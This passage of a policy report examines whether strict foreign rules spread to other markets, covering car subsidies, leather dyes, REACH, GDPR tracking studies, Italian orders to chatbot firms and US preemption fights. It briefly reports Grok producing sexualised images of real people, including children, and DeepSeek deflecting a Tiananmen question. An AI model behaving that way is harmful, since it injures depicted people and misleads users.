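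Companies can want a single rule without wanting a strict one. *Strategies of European Automobile Manufacturers Facing Community Environmental Standards* (Moguen-Toursel, 2004) describes how carmakers welcomed European coordination after the 1973 oil crisis because it promised to harmonise differing national standards. When an exporter calls for the same rule everywhere, it helps to check how strict that rule would be.

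### How a Japanese subsidy improved American cars

In 2009 Japan began paying people roughly $700 to $1,500 to buy a new car that beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. This was 5–10% of the price of an average car, so carmakers had a strong reason to improve models that fell short. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) studied what happened to the same models in the United States, where the subsidy didn't apply.

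They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, as in the earlier example of two states and a chatbot law. Between 2003 and 2019, Japanese companies sold 94 models in both Japan and the United States, and another 42 in the United States but not Japan.

The American fuel economy of both sets of models followed similar trends until 2009, when the trends diverged. Ito and his co-authors estimate that the subsidy raised the American fuel economy of the models sold in both countries by 8.65%. American fuel-economy rules also changed during these years, but both sets came from the same companies, which already met the American standards, mostly by wide margins. The estimates stayed between about 7% and 11% when Ito and his co-authors allowed separate trends for each company, for trucks and for different types of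 car.

American companies sold so few cars in Japan that redesigning them for the subsidy was hardly worthwhile, and the researchers found no meaningful effect on those companies' models. Among the Japanese companies, the improvement was larger for models whose production was concentrated in one place, and smaller for models that had already differed between the two countries. We would expect this pattern if companies were avoiding the expense of engineering a car twice.

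The same models' fuel economy rose by an estimated 25.2% in Japan, about three times as much as in America, so only part of the improvement carried over. The Japanese figure is less certain because every model sold in Japan might have qualified for the subsidy, so the researchers again had to use models sold only in America as the comparison group. The subsidy still reduced carbon dioxide emissions more in America, because carmakers sold more of the affected models there and Americans drove much further.

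| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in fuel economy | 25.2% | 8.65% |
| Affected cars | 2.1 million | 5.4 million |
| Average miles driven per car in 2009 | 3,206 | 11,218 |
| Carbon dioxide saved per affected car each year | 0.16 tonnes | 0.28 tonnes |
| Total saved each year | 0.34 million tonnes | 1.49 million tonnes |

These totals leave out the reactions of competing car models, so Ito and colleagues built a model of both car markets in which every company could change its prices and fuel economy in response to the others. They estimated savings of 0.75 million tonnes a year in Japan and 2.27 million in the United States. About three quarters of the benefit therefore arose in the United States, which had no part in the policy.

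This is better evidence of a de facto effect than the count of companies that mention a foreign law in their reports, because the researchers measured what people could buy and had a reasonable estimate of what they could have bought without the policy. But the policy was a subsidy, and it improved fuel efficiency, which carmakers can charge for because it saves buyers money on petrol. They have less reason to give foreign customers a protection that those customers will never notice.

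Japan also benefits when American cars emit less, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet. But a government has little reason to consider whether its rules make toys safer in another country, because its own citizens gain nothing from that.

### India's leather and Germany's bans

A shopper can't tell whether a shoe contains a carcinogenic dye. In December 1989 Germany, the leading export market for Indian leather, banned consumer goods containing pentachlorophenol (PCP), a preservative, because of the risk of cancer, and soon afterward it rejected several Indian shipments. In July 1994 it banned goods containing any of 22 azo dyes. Tanneries in India and elsewhere routinely used both PCP and the dyes.

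*The State and Collective Action* (Pillai, 2000) studied how tanneries adjusted in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. The state produced almost half of the country's leather exports, and small firms did 90% of the processing. Only 21% of tanneries carried out every stage from raw hide to finished leather. A shoe exporter might therefore use leather that had passed through several workshops, any of which could have added a banned chemical.

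Leading exporters asked the Indian government for help, and two ministries responded by banning production of the chemicals. Regulating chemical producers, rather than finished goods as Germany did, was a practical way to reach firms that had little capacity to test their own leather. The government also cut import duties on better substitutes from 150–200% to 20%, and a state research institute gave the tanneries technical help.

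Tewari and Pillai (2005), in *Global Standards and the Dynamics of Environmental Compliance in India's Leather Industry*, use the industry as a rare example of small suppliers meeting strict foreign standards. By 1998, only about 7–8% of leather samples failed the test for PCP. Pillai argues that cooperation among exporters can't explain why small tanneries complied too, or kept complying after the crisis, and that the government's intervention was crucial.

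India banned the chemicals themselves, but Down To Earth's *Unmade in India* (2005) gives reasons to doubt that Indian shoppers benefited too. Exported leather needed a certificate that it was free of banned chemicals, but leather for sale in India didn't, and a scientist at the state research institute told the magazine that nobody tested it. Exporters were buying better chemicals from Italy and Britain, but only a small part of that improvement reached the Indian market. An engineer at Tamil Nadu's pollution agency said that domestic manufacturers didn't know about certification.

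India had copied the part of the German policy that allowed its exports to continue. German customs could reject shipments that broke the rules, but no Indian official checked shoes sold locally. It was also fairly cheap for tanneries to use one dye for export orders and another for local ones.

Chakraborty (2012), in *Environmental Compliance of Indian Leather Firms in the Post-WTO Period*, found that Indian leather firms became more export-oriented and more compliant over the same years. This is consistent with foreign rules changing how firms behave, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, and a firm can become more compliant without improving what it sells at home.

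Product rules may also do little to protect the people who make the goods. In Dialogue Earth's *Global shoe brands tied to toxic tannery conditions in India*, a worker who packs shoes for export complains of allergies on her hands and face and says that inspectors "only check the products". Foreign buyers can test imported shoes for banned dyes, but those tests don't measure air quality in the factory.

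### What REACH and RoHS require

The EU later set chemical rules for almost every industry through REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards, with more information required for larger quantities. A manufacturer outside the EU can't register a substance itself, so it appoints a representative in the EU or leaves registration to its importers.

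REACH has lighter rules for finished goods. If a sofa contains more than 0.1% by weight of a substance the EU lists as being of very high concern, the supplier has to tell its business customers and any consumer who asks. The EU can also restrict a substance in particular goods, including imports.

One part of REACH works more like a process rule. A factory in the EU needs permission to use certain especially dangerous substances, but a factory elsewhere doesn't, even if it makes goods for European shops. Unless the EU separately restricts the substance in those goods, foreign exporters have little reason to change their products.

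The EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances directive (RoHS) has applied to electrical and electronic goods since July 2006. It originally limited lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of flame retardants, and the EU later added four chemicals used to soften plastics. For most of these substances the limit is 0.1% of the weight of each material in the product, so a laptop can fail because of the solder on one circuit board.

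RoHS seems more likely than registration under REACH to change products outside Europe. Lead-free solder melts at a higher temperature, so a manufacturer has to adjust its production line, and repeatedly switching back for customers elsewhere would be awkward. Registering a chemical requires money and laboratory tests but doesn't change the chemical. Ito and colleagues measure only cars. They mention REACH as a de facto global standard only as an introductory example, alongside Apple's worldwide switch to the USB-C charging port after an EU directive.

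### What other governments copied

Several governments wrote similar laws. The table gives the main similarities and the largest initial gaps.

| Law and year it took effect | Shared with the EU | Missing at first |
|---|---|---|
| California's electronics law, 2007 | Limits on four heavy metals in RoHS | Flame retardants, and most products without a screen |
| China's electronics rules, 2007 | The original RoHS substances | Binding limits, which began in 2019 for twelve types of product |
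| China's rules on new chemicals, 2010 | Safety data before a company makes or imports a substance | Chemicals already in use in China |
| South Korea's chemicals law, 2015 | Registration of new and existing substances | Most existing substances, until an amendment took effect in 2019 |

California, which gave the California effect its name, has also imported standards. Its law ties its limits directly to the European directive. China began by requiring manufacturers to disclose the substances on labels and in manuals. For twelve years, a Chinese factory could remove lead from the televisions it sent to Germany and legally leave it in those it sold in Shanghai, as long as it disclosed the lead.

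South Korea copied more of REACH, but exports don't fully explain why. Its parliament passed the law in 2013, two years after investigators linked disinfectants for household humidifiers to a series of deaths. The scandal better explains the timing, and the EU supplied a model that officials could adapt. Korean companies have until 2030 to register some existing substances. Following the EU also meant loosening a rule in 2025, when South Korea raised the threshold for full registration of new substances from 100 kilograms a year to the EU's one tonne.

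Copying a limit is easier than enforcing it, and even the EU struggles to enforce its own. In 2022, inspectors from across Europe checked about 2,400 products for hazardous chemicals and found that 18% broke the law. Among electrical devices, such as cheap toys, chargers and headphones, the figure was 52%, often because of lead in the solder, which the EU had limited for sixteen years. Inspectors tend to choose products they suspect, so these checks don't represent all goods on sale, but they are a reason not to assume that a country's electronics are lead-free because it has copied RoHS.

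### Exporters that fought the rule abroad

American chemical companies responded to REACH by trying to weaken it. In 2002 the State Department sent its embassies in Europe talking points against the plan, and in 2004 Representative Henry Waxman published documents describing how closely the Bush administration had worked with the industry. European chemical companies objected too. In 2003 the leaders of Germany, France and Britain warned the European Commission about the effect on competitiveness, and the draft the Commission published that year was weaker than its original plan.

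An exporter usually has most to gain from fighting a foreign rule before it becomes law. The California effect depends on the company coming to support a similar rule at home once it has complied, but American chemical companies never advocated an American REACH. When Congress reformed the main American chemicals law in 2016, with industry support, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to evaluate existing chemicals but left out REACH's central requirement, that companies register each chemical with a full set of safety data. It also limited the states' power to regulate chemicals that the agency had dealt with, which gave companies the more uniform rules they had wanted.

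The EU's commitment to strict rules is weakening in chemicals too. In July 2025 the Commission proposed simpler requirements for chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, which it expected to save companies at least €363 million a year. In 2020 it had promised a broader revision of REACH, originally to make it more protective, but it had not proposed one by the end of 2025. The Commission has justified simplification mainly as a way to make European industry more competitive. The delay looks like regulatory chill, although European chemical companies were also struggling with high energy prices and would probably have asked for relief even without great-power competition.

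### The conditions that recur

The strict market has to account for a large share of the company's sales. Japan accounted for around 15–20% of worldwide sales at most major Japanese carmakers, but for almost none at the American ones, which ignored Japan's subsidy. The market also has to stay open, which is less certain between rival powers. Germany was a US ally when its carmakers adapted to American limits, and India had no security dispute with Germany.

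For a stricter standard to spread, making a second version of the product also has to be costly. Cars often meet this condition, but only about a third of the Japanese improvement reached American drivers. Leather met it much less well.

A few large exporters can lobby more effectively than many small ones, as the German carmakers did, but they can also use that influence against stricter standards. American chemical companies lobbied against REACH, and Porsche objected to a carbon limit it couldn't meet. Which side exporters take seems to depend on whether they have already paid to comply.

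Finally, somebody has to check that exporters comply. Germany could reject a container of leather at the border, and a carmaker generally needs official approval before it can sell a new model. Cheap electronics that arrive in individual parcels are harder to inspect. A chatbot doesn't pass through customs, so a regulator has to test the product or obtain the foreign company's records to find out whether the company has followed the rules.

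## Do digital firms give every user the strictest protection? Evidence from privacy and AI products

Online companies can usually tell which country a visitor is in from her IP address, so treating visitors differently by country costs them far less than a second production line costs a carmaker. If companies give everyone the strictest version of a product mainly to avoid paying for a second version, online companies should do so less often than carmakers.

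Many commentators expected privacy to be an exception. Shortly before the GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for all their users, including Americans, whom the law didn't cover. This suggested that running two sets of rules was too expensive even for very rich companies. Two large studies have since examined how other websites reacted to the law, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

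### Websites outside the GDPR's reach

Most web pages contain code from other companies. When someone opens a news article, her browser may contact an advertising network, an analytics firm and a social network, and each can learn what she is reading. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that more than 110,000 websites contacted, from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They grouped the sites by where their owner and audience were, because the law applies if either is in the EU. About 68,600 of the sites had both their owner and their audience outside the EU, so the law didn't cover them.

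The table shows the change immediately after the law took effect. The last column, on cookies, is the better guide to tracking because cookies are small files that let a company recognise the same browser later.

| Owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| Owner in the EU, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
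| Owner elsewhere, audience in the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Both elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

So even websites that could legally ignore the GDPR contacted slightly fewer outside domains. They had contacted about 15 each, and a 2.2% cut is roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. The cut was about 29% as large as the one on fully European sites. That happens to be close to the share of Japan's fuel-economy improvement that reached American drivers, which was a third.

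However, a website can restore a tracker within hours, unlike a car, which keeps its better engine. By November 2018, sites that the law didn't cover contacted more outside domains than before it took effect. Their cookie use also returned to its old level, and fell again only in October, around when new versions of Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began blocking many tracking cookies. Cookie use stayed lower on the sites that the law covered.

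Peukert and colleagues suggest that some owners wanted to avoid running two versions of their site, or expected other countries to pass similar laws. Many were also unsure whether the GDPR applied to them, because nobody yet knew how regulators would decide that a foreign site was targeting Europeans. The rebound fits this last explanation best. Nervous owners could relax after a few months without a fine, but those who found a second version too expensive would have kept the strict one.

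The law affected so much of the web at once that the study has no clean control group, so its estimates depend on timing. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which had broken two months earlier, is another possible explanation, but websites also cut their connections to trackers from companies other than Facebook. Piracy sites, whose owners presumably don't worry much about privacy law, showed no significant change, which makes a general shift in web technology a less likely explanation. The computers that visited the sites were in California, so they could have missed changes that only Europeans saw, but Peukert and colleagues found the same basic result in data from a browser extension with users in both the EU and the United States.

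### Rights for Europeans only

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examined what companies promised their users by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. For 150 sites aimed at Americans, researchers also read the policies by hand and checked them against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data deleted. They scored each policy twice, once for a customer in the EU and once for one in the United States.

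By October 2018, the average policy met 2.98 of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-two policies met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but ten did for Americans.

In this study, 58 of the 150 policies protected Europeans better than Americans, although people sometimes summarise it as finding that most American services did so. Most of the other policies treated both groups alike because they gave few of these rights to anybody. The stronger finding is that most of the 70 services that had improved protection for at least some users since April kept some or all of the new rights from Americans.

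Firms limited the new privacy rights by region in several ways. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites and left the American one alone. Pinterest added the new rights to its American policy but addressed them only to users in the European Economic Area. Airbnb told all users in its April 2018 policy that they could ask it to erase their data. In January 2019 it limited this to "certain jurisdictions", which is a reason not to assume that a worldwide protection is permanent.

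Frankenreiter also tested whether some companies treated everyone alike to avoid the cost of a second version. If so, companies with a large share of European visitors should have been especially likely to adopt one policy, as should small companies, which have fewer customers over whom to spread that cost. But the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and large sites were more likely than small ones to treat everyone alike.

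Customers' preferences seemed to matter more. In Frankenreiter's model, a dating or adult site had an 80.6% chance of extending its new protections to everyone, compared with 23.5% for an online shop of the same size. These percentages are rough because the model used only 70 sites, but the pattern makes sense, since people are more anxious about who can see their dating profile than about who knows what they bought online. This is some of the better evidence that trust gives companies a reason to protect people, though it also suggests that the reason is weak for many products.

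The largest companies may have had a political motive. Facebook announced its worldwide policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Frankenreiter asks in a ProMarket article whether the company mainly wanted to reassure users and regulators. If so, pressure at home helped spread a foreign rule.

### Why both findings can be true

The two studies measured different protections. A company that promises users a right to have their data deleted can limit it to Europeans by adding a sentence to its privacy policy. Removing a tracker from a web page, however, protects every visitor unless the company builds the page to load differently in different countries. Frankenreiter also makes this point, and accepts that privacy policies can't show the whole effect of the law.

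The result for sites outside the law is an average, so it is also compatible with most companies having done nothing for Americans. If one website in ten cut its outside connections by 22% and the other nine did nothing, the average cut would be 2.2%.

The studies also covered different kinds of site. Frankenreiter chose some of the most visited sites in the United States, while Peukert and colleagues included tens of thousands of small ones and found that the less popular sites made most of the changes. The owner of a small site may have found it easier to delete a tracker than to pay a lawyer to work out whether European law applied, whereas a large firm like Amazon already has many lawyers.

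Privacy policies can overstate protection too. Facebook promised users everywhere much the same treatment, but it turned on facial recognition automatically only for people outside the EU.

### Tracking by country in 2025

Both studies cover the first months of a new law, when companies were still working out how to comply. More recent measurements show a much larger gap between places.

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) opened the same popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. They monitored each site for 60 seconds without clicking anything, and compared the 420 sites that loaded in every country. The average site made 4.2 tracker connections when visited from Germany, 5.3 from Spain and 11.7 from California. The average was 4.8 across the two EU countries, 50.5% lower than the 9.7 across the other eight.

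Yu and colleagues also recorded where each site showed a banner about cookies or data collection. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed one in all ten countries, which they consider a moderate Brussels effect. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none anywhere. Because so many sites and trackers behaved differently outside the EU, the researchers conclude that European law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield".

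The 28% probably overstates how much protection spread, because a site can show a banner and still start tracking before the visitor answers it. On 36 of the sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California. Americans may therefore see a European-style banner without getting the same protection.

Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, found an even larger difference. They visited 743 websites from eight places in North America, Europe and Asia, using four browsers and making ten visits for each combination. In one set of visits they ignored the banners, and in the other they clicked whatever button accepted the most tracking. The figures below are for Chrome.

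| Visiting from | Tracking and advertising domains before accepting | After accepting |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 |

A visitor in Ohio encountered more trackers before giving any consent than a visitor in France did after accepting all tracking. But the French visitor's protection depends heavily on not clicking "accept", and 72% of people clicked it in a user study that Prasad and colleagues cite. If 72% accept in both places and the rest encounter only the trackers present before consent, the average visitor encounters about 27 tracker domains per site in France and about 54 in Ohio. On that rough calculation, the GDPR's practical advantage is about 50%, not the 81% that the figures before consent suggest.

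Choosing a different browser also helps, especially where the law is weak. Brave, which blocks many trackers by default, cut the number of these domains by 31% in Ohio and 13% in France compared with Chrome.

Neither study can prove that privacy law caused the differences. Advertisers may be keener to track Americans, for example. Yu and colleagues looked only at what happens when a page first loads, and Prasad and colleagues had to drop 26% of their original sites, often because the sites blocked automated visitors. The two studies also used different lists of trackers, so the counts of 11.7 for California and 48.5 for Ohio aren't comparable. Still, 68 popular websites showed a banner only in Germany and Spain, which is hard to explain unless they were responding to European law.

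Website owners can buy the tools to limit a protection to visitors from certain places along with the consent banner, so these websites don't need to be technically sophisticated. In 990 of 4,200 visits, Yu and colleagues saw a connection to a location service run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent software.

A strict law isn't enough to protect people from tracking. South Korea requires websites to get people's consent before tracking them, much as the EU does, yet only 1.8% of popular Korean sites showed a consent banner, and 75.9% connected to at least one tracker. Yu and colleagues think enforcement explains much of the difference between countries. By March 2026, European authorities had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, to companies that processed data without a proper legal basis. This explanation is plausible, but the only two countries in the study with vigorous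 enforcement were Germany and Spain, both in the EU, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of everything else the two have in common.

Geofencing lets companies cheaply limit protections to the countries that require them, so one strict market is less likely to protect users everywhere. It also weakens the argument that strict rules hold a country's companies back against foreign competitors. If the United States required chatbots to get users' permission before sharing conversations with advertisers, an American company could obey at home and still offer a laxer version in Brazil or Indonesia, where it competes with Chinese companies. The United States would then gain less by loosening the rule, because the rule would do little to hold the company back abroad.

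### Italy's orders to chatbot companies

For AI products, the best evidence comes from disputes between companies and regulators. Several in Italy show how one regulator's demands can change a product differently for different people.

Replika is a companion chatbot from the San Francisco company Luka. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the chatbot could not check users' ages and gave replies unsuitable for children. The Garante's final decision on Replika's privacy notice and age checks, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records how Luka responded.

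Luka first blocked its app and website in Italy. At the end of March it told the authority that it had added an age gate, which asks for a date of birth, to all its registration pages. It had also stopped offering sexual conversations to new users, though people already using Replika on February 1 could continue them. Luka mentioned no country limit when it described these changes, so the Italian order may have changed the product for users outside Italy too.

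In June Luka also promised that when the service reopened in Italy, nobody there would be able to have sexual conversations with it, and paying users would get a version with "romantic but not sexual" content. Luka probably did not plan to end such conversations everywhere, since it would then have had little need for a promise specific to Italy.

The age gate also shows how little a new feature can achieve. If a child entered a date of birth that was too recent, Luka used the account details and a browser cookie to stop the child from entering a different one for 24 hours. A 14-year-old could presumably try another browser and email address, or wait a day. In 2025 the Garante still found gaps in the age checks and gave Luka thirty days to fix them. The Garante's press release *AI* (2025) puts the fine at €5 million and mentions an appeal and a new investigation into how Luka trains its model.

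Another Italian authority, the AGCM, enforces competition and consumer law. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned people clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure*, the chat window had carried only a generic notice that the text was AI-generated and for reference. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January that the authority had closed the case after making DeepSeek's proposed changes binding.

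The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes the settlement and similar ones with the French company Mistral and NOVA AI, a Turkish service offering access to several chatbots. All three companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information for people about to register or pay. The authority didn't find that any of them had broken the law. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that they had 120 days to comply or risk a fine.

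A warning in Italian does little for a user in Brazil or Japan. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, and any improvement in its model could help people everywhere. But in its announcement, the authority gives no target and acknowledges that current technology can't prevent hallucinations entirely. Italy could easily check the warning by opening the app, but the commitment to reduce hallucinations is much harder to check.

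In these cases, the AGCM asked a Chinese, a French and a Turkish company for much the same warnings, which looks like ordinary consumer protection rather than an attempt to use consumer law against a rival country's companies. None of the three was American, though, so we can't tell from these cases whether Italy would treat an American chatbot the same way.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. Some of the images showed children. X first restricted the editing feature to paying users, so fewer people could make the images, but the company could charge those who still did.

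On January 14, 2026, X announced two broader changes, which DW quotes. Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including those who paid. X would also "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, only in places where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* interprets the editing ban as worldwide and the generation ban as local. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, describes the editing ban as local too, but the company's wording supports the first reading.

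Geofencing works especially badly against sexual deepfakes, because the victim and the user may live in different countries. Suppose a woman lives where fake bikini pictures are illegal, and a man who dislikes her lives where they aren't. If X checks only his location, he can still generate the pictures and send them to her colleagues. To protect people in one country, a company therefore has to restrict users in all the others. Crisis lines and age checks don't have this gap when a company applies them country by country, because they protect the person using the chatbot.

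Several governments weren't satisfied with X's announcement. The Philippines banned Grok afterwards, following Malaysia and Indonesia, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. The report adds that it wasn't immediately clear where the geoblock would apply. California's attorney general had already opened an investigation, and Britain and France said they would keep up the pressure. So many governments acted in the same few weeks that it is impossible to say which of them caused the company to change course. Bradford's theory would suggest that the large markets did, but the three Southeast Asian countries took the most drastic action.

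The change may also have covered only part of the product. X's statement referred to Grok's account and to Grok within X. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) mentions reports that people could still use the feature in other apps. Users in the same country might therefore have had different protection depending on which app they used.

### Products kept out of a market

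A company can also respond to a strict rule by not offering its product where the rule applies. Luka did this in Italy under a regulator's order, and larger companies have chosen to do so in the EU.

In June 2024 Meta postponed its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' posts. Meta released the assistant there in March 2025, at first with text chat only. Apple also announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. Americans got the features in October 2024 and European iPhone owners about five months later. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law, so Apple's delay is weak evidence about whether consumer protection holds up products, although people who want looser rules can cite both cases.

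Europeans who waited for these products missed any benefits and avoided any harms in the meantime. Both companies came back within a year, which supports Bradford's view that the EU market is too valuable to leave for long. A small chatbot company that would have to hire its first European lawyer might stay out, and hardly anyone would notice.

Companies sometimes withdraw a product from an age group instead of a country. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 across its whole platform by late November. Regulators had questioned the company, and families in the United States had sued it over harm to their children. A company in that position has good reasons not to limit the ban to certain countries, because it is hard to defend offering British teenagers a chatbot that is too dangerous for American ones.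 Lawsuits and press coverage can also make a laxer version expensive to offer, even if the software for it costs nothing.

### Protections in the model and around it

Siegmann and Anderljung's idea of early forking suggests which of these protections are likely to spread.

| Where the protection sits | Example | How easily a company can limit it to one country |
|---|---|---|
| In the model itself, through training | Fewer invented facts in DeepSeek's answers | With difficulty, since it may need a second model |
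| In a control around the model | Grok's block on generating bikini pictures | Easily, as X's geoblock shows |
| In the rules for accounts | Replika's age gate | Easily, when people register |
| On the screen | Warnings about hallucinations in Italian | Very easily |

Most of the protections regulators obtained in these cases are in the last three rows. These are practical to ask for because an official can check in a minute whether a warning appears, and a company can add one within weeks.

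The line between a model and its settings isn't sharp, because a developer can train one model to follow different instructions in different countries. The same model could refuse sexual role-play in Italy and allow it in Texas, so the company may be able to switch even a trained behaviour on or off by location. People can sometimes get around a location setting by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else. An adult or a child in Rome could use one to get the laxer version.

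Unlike a warning in the interface, protection built into a model usually carries over when other companies use the model in their own products. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run. A model that produces fewer made-up facts will usually do so in another company's app as well, but the Italian warning below DeepSeek's chat window doesn't appear there. For example, the AGCM had to obtain a separate set of warnings from NOVA AI, which offers a single interface to other companies' chatbots.

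Whatever a company builds into its model can reach users in other countries, including restrictions they don't want. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket that the cost of running two versions could spread censorship as well as privacy protections. The Italian investigation found a possible example. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, DeepSeek's chatbot replied, "Let's talk about something else", which the AGCM thought might be automated censorship, according to ECC-Net Italia. One reply can't show whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a filter that DeepSeek could have switched off in Italy. Either way, a user in Italy got an answer that suited the Chinese government, and a warning about hallucinations wouldn't have told her what was missing.

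## The United States: national pressure to loosen, state pressure to tighten

The United States has no general federal law on AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, relies mostly on a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and state legislatures have written most of the rules that mention AI. Anyone who wants looser rules for the whole country therefore has to stop the states from setting stricter ones, usually through preemption. Its supporters have tried several times since May 2025 and have so far won much less than they wanted.

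### The moratorium that the Senate removed

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. States could still have applied general laws, such as a ban on fraud, to AI companies. But they probably could not have enforced a law requiring chatbots to show a crisis line, because the bill made no exception for child safety.

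In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws that didn't put an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI. She abandoned the compromise the next day, arguing that it would still let technology companies exploit children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once his side had clearly lost. Still, Cruz and the AI companies couldn't keep enough Republicans on their side, despite having spent that spring warning about China.

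In November 2025, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In the same post, he warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, where a national security argument should be most persuasive, but dropped the idea in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and thought both sides were entrenched.

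### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China, and argues that American companies can win only without "cumbersome regulation".

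A president can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one by passing a statute, a federal agency can override one under a power that Congress gave it, and a court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution. The order therefore instructs officials to use these routes, each of which has limits.

| Instruction | Limit |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | A judge has to agree that the state law is unlawful |
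| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and denies some broadband money to states that have them | Federal law has to allow the condition |
| Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | The conditions can apply only to grants that the agencies have discretion over |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard, and the FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state law | Neither agency can go beyond the powers Congress gave it |
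| Two White House advisers draft a preemption bill | Congress has to pass it |

The order's child-safety exemption covers only the last row, though people often describe it as general. It bars the advisers from proposing that Congress override lawful state protections for children. The order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over those protections or the Commerce Department from listing them as onerous.

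Officials have been slow to carry out some of these instructions. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list by March 11, 2026, but it still hadn't done so after the Justice Department joined its first lawsuit in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In July the administration published a proposal against state AI laws. The proposal singled out a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

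But a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), says the administration helped kill AI bills in states such as Utah and Florida. Republicans run both states, so their legislators had little wish to fight a Republican president. This regulatory chill is unusually visible because the bills existed and officials in Washington openly objected to them.

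### The Great American AI Act and the new Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products.

This is close to the distinction between process rules and market-access rules. A state could still require a chatbot to tell users that it isn't human, but it couldn't require the developer to publish a summary of the model's training data. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office confirmed that a California law requiring such a summary would be preempted, along with part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The Future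 of Privacy Forum thinks most chatbot laws would be fairly safe, but sees a problem with any that force a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. The earlier examples from Italy suggest that protections requiring such changes are the most likely to reach users elsewhere.

The draft would also have imposed new duties on the largest developers, including public safety frameworks, outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. These duties concern catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, and would do little for a consumer cheated by an AI shopping assistant. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a "federal ceiling".

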